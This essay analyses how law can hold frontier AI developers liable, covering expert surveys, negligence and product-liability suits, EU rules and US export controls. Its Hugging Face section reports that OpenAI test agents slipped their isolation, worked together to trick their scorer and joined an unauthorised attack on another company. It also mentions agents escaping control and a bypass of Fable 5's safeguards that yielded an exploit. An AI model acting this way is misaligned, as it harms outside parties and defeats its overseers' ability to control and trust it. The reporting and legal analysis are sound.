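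Acting early carries a risk because AI capabilities advance faster than evidence about their dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in ineffective measures, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Rules that make developers disclose more can ease this dilemma by producing some of the missing evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) bases its principles on "trust but verify", without arguing for or against any particular bill.

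### Are duties on developers too blunt?

Critics object most strongly to placing the duty on developers. *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality* (Howell, 2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that such duties are too blunt. Howell reasons that an artist who had to pay for any offence caused by other people's adaptations would stop publishing, and that a carmaker that had to prevent every misuse of its cars, including their use to carry a bomb, could never let them leave its control.

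Howell concluded that AI developers under similar duties could not safely release a model for others to build on. She criticised most AI regulation, including the EU's AI Act and SB 1047, a California frontier-model bill that the governor vetoed the following month. She also suspected that some developers welcomed regulation because it would favour closed systems like their own.

Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors uses cars to argue the opposite. In Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), he says that making Australian businesses responsible for risks inside a model is like telling drivers to install their own airbags. Howell is more persuasive about harms that depend on what a user intends, since a carmaker cannot tell which buyer is a bomber. Sadler is more persuasive about faults that the deployer cannot see or fix, because a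 driver cannot redesign the car.

Howell and Good Ancestors disagree most directly about open-weight models. Good Ancestors cites a 2025 study by Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues, in which models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests before the researchers removed their safeguards and about 95% afterwards. Both sides accept that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. Howell concludes that it is futile to hold the developer responsible for what follows, while Good Ancestors sees release as the last chance to prevent the harm. Howell's worry about open release is plausible, because a rule that applies at release could stop some models from being published at all. But it is a stronger objection to making developers liable for every consequence than to requiring them to run a defined test.

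### The AI Legislation Stress Test

Supporters of an Australian AI Act often need to show that existing measures fall short, and Good Ancestors tried to do so with a survey. Sadler and colleagues published the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test* on 19 August 2025, presenting it as an answer to the government's call for a gap analysis. They adapted a method that the UK government uses to compare national risks, and asked 64 experts about five threats:

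- Unreliable agents bungle the task a user gave them, or fabricate the result.
- Unauthorised agents competently pursue something the user did not ask for.
- Open-weight misuse means stripping the safeguards from a published model.
- Access to dangerous capabilities means that a model helps people to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.
- Loss of control means that a system escapes its developer, for example by copying itself.

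Good Ancestors reported these results:

| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Moderate or greater harm likely within five years | High impact if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

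"Likely" meant a chance of at least 55%. Moderate harm started at nine deaths or A$20 million in economic costs, a low bar for a whole country over five years. High impact started at 41 deaths or A$200 million a year. Few of the experts expected loss of control, but 54% thought it would be catastrophic if it happened, with over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs.

The experts had backgrounds in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law, and Australians for AI Safety described them as coming from "top universities, law firms and AI labs". Sadler and colleagues did not explain in that press release or in their article for The Strategist how they had recruited the 64, or how many others had declined. If they recruited mainly among people who already worked on AI safety, the percentages would overstate the concern among experts generally.

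Good Ancestors had also taken a position before it ran the survey. Earlier in 2025, it coordinated a federal election campaign for an AI Safety Institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails (*Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*). This is a reason to look closely at how the group presented the experts' answers, though it does not make those answers wrong.

The survey asked about "current Australian Government measures", but the press release announced that experts had found "current laws" inadequate, which is a narrower claim. An expert could have answered "inadequate" because regulators had too little money, or because Australia had no AI Safety Institute at the time, while thinking that the law was adequate. The ratings therefore can't show whether Australia needs a new Act, amendments to existing ones or better enforcement. Sadler and colleagues favour an Act for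 general-purpose models, but the press release says that "both camps are partially right" and that existing regulation should be strengthened where possible.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a larger survey, of 272 specialists from 37 countries, by the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A researcher from MIT FutureTech contributed to the Stress Test, so the two projects are not fully independent. Someone who thinks developers should bear most of the responsibility may still prefer to impose it through negligence law.

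### Which premises can cases test?

Court cases can reveal whether a harm-based rule can be applied in time, but not whether law should target harms instead of methods, or how much innovation a country should give up for a smaller risk of catastrophe.

Several of the other premises are factual:

- General law binds developers. An injured person's lawsuit can test this, and so can a regulator's attempt to enforce an order against a developer overseas. The same cases test the opposing claim that existing law leaves developers free to release dangerous models.
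- Legislatures can close gaps by amending existing law. The test is how long a known gap stays open and whether the amendment covers the company that can prevent the harm.
- Developers are best placed to reduce the risk. Investigations of incidents can show whether the failure began in the model, in the vendor's product or in the way the deployer used it, and who could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

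Cases are less useful for testing two other factual premises. Economists would have to compare places with and without AI-specific laws over several years to find out whether such laws drive away investment. Whether the gravest risks come from a model's capabilities is mainly a technical question, which researchers can investigate by testing models before release.

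## Holding developers liable after harm under general law

After a model causes harm, the injured person can sue the developer for negligence or for supplying a defective product. A government can bring a consumer protection case or a prosecution. Each route requires different proof.

| Kind of law | Who usually brings the case | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The injured person | The developer owed them a duty of care and broke it, which caused their loss |
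| Product liability | The injured person | The product was defective and the defect caused the injury, even if the developer was careful |
| Consumer protection | A government agency | The company misled people or did business unfairly |
| Computer crime | A prosecutor | The defendant knowingly got into a computer without permission |

Most of the cases against frontier developers so far are in the United States, where the rules vary from state to state.

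### Negligence when the victim is a stranger

A driver owes a duty of care to everyone else on the road. It is less obvious that a model developer owes one to a patient in a hospital the developer has never heard of. Courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen this kind of harm to this kind of person, not whether it could have named the victim.

If escaped AI agents attacked a company's computers, the company could argue by analogy with *Home Office v Dorset Yacht*, an English case from 1970. Seven young offenders left an island camp at night while their guards were in bed, took a yacht and damaged another. The owner of the damaged yacht had no dealings with the government, which ran the camp. The House of Lords held that the guards could nevertheless owe the owner a duty of care, because they were in charge of the offenders and could foresee the damage an escape might cause.

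The duty is narrower when the victim has lost only money. In 2019, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not sue in negligence for lost trade alone. A company that had to close its website for a week because of an AI agent might face the same obstacle.

Causation is even harder to prove when another organisation has deployed the model. If the triage assistant rates a heart attack as minor, the patient has to show that a carefully made model would have given a higher rating, that the nurse would have acted on it, and that earlier treatment would have helped. The developer can blame the vendor's instructions to the model, or the hospital for not having a second person check the rating. A foreseeable mistake by someone else does not normally free the first careless party from liability, but the patient still needs evidence of what the model did. If the vendor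 bought the model through a cloud catalogue, the developer may not have a record of the conversation.

### When is a model a defective product?

Under product liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the developer was careless. But American courts have generally applied it to objects, not ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The court held that the information in the book was not a product. A developer can argue that a chatbot's answers are not a product either.

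Even if a model is a product, it isn't clear what would make it defective. Under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. An engineer can probably find the fault in a kettle that shocks one user in a million, but a model that gives terrible advice just as rarely may be working exactly as its developer built it. Claimants therefore generally challenge design choices, such as the lack of an age check or a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users, rather than a single answer.

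That approach partly succeeded in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. She sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to rule, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

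Google did not run the app, but Garcia said Google had contributed technology to it, and the judge let her pursue a claim against Google as the maker of a component. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, and so assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

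*Raine v. OpenAI* involves a frontier developer more directly. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They argue that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was defective and that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI denies causing the death. It says the boy broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

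Many similar cases have followed. In June 2026, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combined claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Florida sued the same month, making ten claims that included strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits. Many of the accusations echo those in a case over social media that states had recently settled with Meta, as Bernard and Hendrix point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. In mid-November the company still faced several lawsuits over suicides, delusions and violent crimes, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging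 Face and other incidents* (2026).

These cases show that claimants can get a model developer into court. But OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so the cases do not test whether a developer is liable when a hospital or bank deploys the developer's model. The claim against Google in the Garcia case came closer to testing this, but it ended in the settlement.

### The EU's new product liability rules

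The EU has settled by legislation some questions that American courts are still working out. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

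The directive also covers companies further up the supply chain. If the vendor's triage assistant runs on a frontier model, that model is probably a component of the assistant. If a flaw in the model made the assistant defective, a patient could claim against the vendor, the developer or both, even without a contract with either. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the patient can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, takes on the manufacturer's liability.

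Two rules make it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

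This makes developers liable only to individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. A company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Member states may abolish that defence, but where they keep it, frontier developers might use it often, because scientists still understand little about how their models work.

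The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small model as a hobby is therefore exempt. A company that publishes an open-weight model to attract customers to its paid services has a weaker claim to the exemption, and courts will have to decide where commercial activity begins. If a vendor builds a commercial product on an exempt model, the vendor is liable for defects that come from the model, and the injured person cannot use the directive against the model's developer.

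### Cases that regulators bring

Regulators can sometimes act before anyone is injured. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's attorney general can enforce it without showing that anyone lost money. Private claimants can sue only if they have lost money or property. The court can order a company to change its practices and return what it took from people, and can impose civil penalties in cases brought by public prosecutors, but it cannot award damages.

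Deception is the easiest of these claims to apply to a developer, because it depends on what the company told the public rather than on how its model works. Awkwardly, this makes a developer that publishes detailed safety promises easier to accuse than one that says little, because a regulator can check those promises.

Privacy law can apply even earlier, at the training stage. In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had processed personal data to train ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not told people enough about it. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. In March 2026, three years after the Garante started looking into ChatGPT, a court in Rome annulled the fine. Data protection law undoubtedly applied to companies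 that handle personal data, but that broad coverage did not produce a lasting penalty in this case.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tests general law differently, because the developer's own models did the damage before their release, and no customer was involved. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt was on contract to METR from another research organisation.

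OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It gave tens of thousands of AI agents separate tasks, each requiring an agent to retrieve a piece of data to prove it had broken into a target. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used for a break-in, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. They worked together on ways to trick the software that would score them, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, OpenAI's explanation was that the models had inferred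 that Hugging Face might be storing the answers.

The agents had been assigned to hack, but nobody had asked them to attack another company. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their tasks and took part anyway. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

In court, the investigators' report would be strong evidence of what happened at Hugging Face, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's staff should have noticed beforehand. This is mainly because the three researchers studied what the agents did in the attack, not earlier incidents during training or how OpenAI investigated the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted anything important it removed.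 They also had to rely heavily on their own AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the huge volume of records.

### Whether anyone committed a crime

At a Senate hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the incident. He said the result "would read like a criminal indictment". Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

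But the law does not treat software as an employee, and software has no guilty mind that a court could attribute to its owner. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarized a recent federal appeals ruling as meaning that an AI agent cannot violate hacking law, but its user might. Prosecutors would have to show that a person at OpenAI had the necessary state of mind.

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the attack while it was happening. Even the Act's provision on reckless damage requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's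 computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not use the current Act to bring charges over these incidents.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks there may be more room for a legal case each time an AI agent escapes. The first company could say it did not know its agents were capable of this, but after a second or third incident, companies can no longer say so. That is a good argument for negligence, where the question is what a careful company would have foreseen. It is less persuasive for hacking, because a company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that they are inside a particular company's computers.

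Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that no one had filed criminal charges by 13 October, and that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to "AI agent operators". Bailey doubted that changing the law would necessarily help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be technology-neutral. A legislature could keep the law neutral by creating a "failure to prevent" offence, which punishes a company for not stopping a crime and does not require proof that its managers intended one.

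California had already passed a narrower measure, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, relied on this section when it sued OpenAI on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's claim that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission, or caused others to, in breach of California's computer crime law, which also allows civil lawsuits.

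OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". LASST faces two difficulties. The new section rules out one excuse, but it does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and developers can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The computer crime law also gives the right to sue to the computer's owner or lessee, and LASST is neither. The suit relies on both a neutral hacking law and a rule that names AI, which suggests that California's legislature did not trust general law alone to deal with autonomous agents.

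### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two general laws: the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which dates from 1872 and lets public authorities stop a public nuisance. Neither law requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in.

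Bonta makes three main allegations:

- The attack was foreseeable. OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, but removed safeguards from them during testing and ran them in an environment with known kinds of weakness. In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out.
- OpenAI misled the public. It had promised close monitoring and secure test environments, but did not follow its own policies.
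- The danger continues. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI has publicly replied that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's promise to keep working with the attorney general's office.

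The point about other labs could help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors. But if everyone in the industry knew about the problem, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Following common practice is also not a complete defence. In a 1932 case about tugboats that had no radios to receive storm warnings, a US appeals court held that a whole industry can be careless.

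The court must decide whether OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to deceive people, and whether testing models in this way was an unfair or unlawful business practice. For the nuisance claim, it must decide whether the testing substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares.

Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends beyond its traditional subjects, such as blocked roads and foul smells. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply public nuisance to opioid marketing. Bonta's case differs from both because he objects to an activity inside the company, not a product it sold. OpenAI could reply that the attack is over and that it has fixed the weaknesses, which would leave the court nothing to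 stop. The 80 other incidents are therefore important to the state's case.

Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up its profits from the practices and repay the money people lost. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant $200,000. But California courts can count each misleading statement to a customer as a separate violation. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The deception claim may therefore cost OpenAI far more than the break-in.

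Coverage and enforcement are relatively easy here because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, where a California court can compel it to obey. The difficult questions are whether the two laws apply to what OpenAI did and whether an order would come in time. Product liability would have been a poor fit because OpenAI had not put the experimental models on the market. The new EU directive would not have helped Hugging Face either, since it gives companies no right to claim.

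### What the threat of liability can deter

Lawsuits can change a company's behaviour long before a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November. Legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason.

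Liability deters less when a company can't pay, which can happen after harms far smaller than a trillion-dollar disaster. Hackers stole the data of millions of customers from the genetic testing company 23andMe in 2023, and the company filed for bankruptcy about two years later. California did not sue until 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ DNA Data*. The stolen data had already been on sale on the dark web by then, and a court order could not make it private again.

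As a partial solution, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages when a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been a huge one, so that the developer pays for the risk of catastrophe while it still has the money. The Hugging Face attack seems to be the sort of near miss he had in mind. But the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If Hugging Face had lost $2 million, a court following that guidance would seldom award more than $20 million in punitive damages, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

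Delay is another problem, because models change faster than courts decide cases. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, less than six months after the Raines sued over it. A judgment on an old model can still establish a principle for the next one, but cases that settle, as the Garcia case did, end without a judgment.

To get a court to act earlier, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law on 12 November 2026. They want an order against the companies' practices, not damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups must first show that they themselves lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this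 easier in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to fight an unfair practice. Even so, lawyers doubt that anyone can use a lawsuit to prevent an AI catastrophe, according to the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*

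## Using general powers to stop a model before or just after release

Lawsuits over AI can take years, but on 12 June 2026 the US government took two frontier models off the market in one evening. It used export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad. Until then, these controls had affected AI mainly by limiting chip sales.

The Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that the company would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

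Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls at the end of the month, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### How export-control law can apply to a model

Applying export controls to a model takes four steps:

1. The item: the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce control goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something.
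2. The export: sending a controlled item out of the country is an export. So is releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". An engineer in California who gives controlled chip designs to a Canadian colleague at the next desk has legally exported them to Canada.
3. The licence: Commerce publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters need permission to send them to certain places.
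4. The letter: Commerce can also tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter.

Models were not on the export control list. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have added model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so Commerce sent a letter instead. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes a letter this broad as unprecedented.

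Lutnick cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

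### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, text crosses the border, but the weights stay on the server. Commerce's export bureau said in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. Companies have relied on those opinions since, as Mayer Brown notes. The bureau added in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not alone count as a release of it, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

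Commerce could reply that a rival with access to a model can eventually copy it through distillation, which means sending the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the argument weak, because the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

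Commerce might have a better case if it controlled only particular outputs. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that an output which helps someone carry out a cyberattack could be controlled "technology". But the letter restricted access to the whole of both models, including for harmless requests.

The letter's reach is also odd, since it covered Canadians and Britons although the military-intelligence rule concerns specific countries. In a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technology, and which foreign military use he was worried about.

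Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was plausible on its face, but he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written after the text was available, called the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain". In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce didn't have it. Whether Commerce already has that power also matters to companies that rent chips to foreign customers.

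No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once it regained access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from the company's lawyers.

Even if the order was lawful, export controls were a poor match for the danger. They restrict foreigners' access, but an American criminal can also use a model to break into computers. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have complied with the order and kept selling both models to Americans. The controls would also be much weaker against an open-weight model, because the regulations exempt software that a company has already published widely.

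### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Amazon, a host that also invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, warned that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon. By Sacks's account, which Rozenshtein relays, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when the company refused.

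In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Anthropic also said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had helped it test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, developers could release almost nothing.

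Besides finding flaws, Amazon's researchers in one case received an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Officials had reason to take that seriously. Anthropic's strongest point is its comparison with other models, because withdrawing Fable 5 does little for security if attackers can get the same help from them. The four members of Congress asked Commerce whether it had tested other models to the same standard and requested the results.

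Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Anthropic then trained a new filter with the government's help. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the filter blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

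### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that promised a gentler approach. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may help officials choose those partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

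Taking part is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for releasing them. But another section preserves agencies' existing powers, including export control. The letter to Anthropic was therefore consistent with the order's wording, though hardly with its spirit.

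On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and that the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI scheduled it for the next day.

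A week later, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, described officials deciding which organisations could use the newest models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases.

### Does this amount to licensing?

The letter required a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but people disagree about whether other developers now need permission too. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks they do. In his Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026), he calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

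The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that several steps together amount to such a system, though no single one creates it: the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, OpenAI then agreed to a limited release, and officials later gave OpenAI a green light. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion.

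The administration can reasonably reply that, formally, no published rule requires a developer to ask before releasing a model, and a company breaks no law by declining to join the voluntary scheme. But Sacks's defence of the export controls undermines this reply. By his account, the government made a request, Anthropic refused, and the government then resorted to compulsion. Any developer that receives a similar request now has to consider that refusing could lead to the same result.

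Most licensing systems also give applicants some protection. Someone who fails a driving test can read the rules, find out what went wrong and try again. The government finished its framework for frontier models in August but had still not published it by mid-October. Conner listed basic questions that remained open at that point, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments such as Britain's, which tests American models before release.

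A developer has no clear route of appeal. Export regulations let a company appeal to an under secretary at Commerce, but Lutnick, who signed the letter, supervises that official. The 2018 Act also excludes most ordinary court review of agency decisions, though a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or goes beyond the statute. The executive order gives developers no rights they could enforce in court.

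### Room for retaliation

The suspicion of retaliation comes from an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. In February and March 2026, the administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk", told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the official record justifying those actions as "slim".

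The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in that case, argues that the export controls were either another punishment or a misguided security measure, since models with similar abilities were not subject to them. It also objects on free-speech grounds. In the 1990s, EFF challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that the US Constitution protects computer code as speech.

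Some evidence suggests that the export controls were a security decision rather than retaliation against Anthropic. Amazon had reported a specific flaw, the controls lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI also faced restrictions, though milder ones. But Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, publicly celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct. Just Security suggests that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining what the threat was, what a company must do about it and whether other models pose the same risk.

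### Stopping a model without defining a safe one

Export controls did what lawsuits could not, covering a frontier developer and taking effect shortly after release, with a threat of penalties that made Anthropic comply within hours. But the letter contained nothing that would help a developer make its next model safe.

Another company preparing a model with similar abilities would need to know how long to test, which kinds of bypass matter and how often its safeguards may fail. Anthropic's filter stopped one technique more than 99% of the time, but Commerce has not said whether 99% is the standard or whether it applies to other techniques. Anthropic said afterwards that the industry needs "a consistent way to assess and fix" such bypasses, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

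The Cato Institute (2026) adds that almost nobody had expected export controls to cover access to a model, so developers could not have planned for them. Negligence law is also vague, but judges publish their reasons, and each case makes the next one easier to predict. When the government sends a private letter without reasons, other companies can only guess how the controls might apply to them.

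Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, accepts that the government was right to act on an urgent warning. He told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, that the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone but had only one tool to do it. He called the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said that businesses can't plan without rules. Microsoft has an interest because it sells access to both companies' models, but its customers have the same problem. Nolan reports a British lawmaker's complaint that hospitals had lost important technology overnight.

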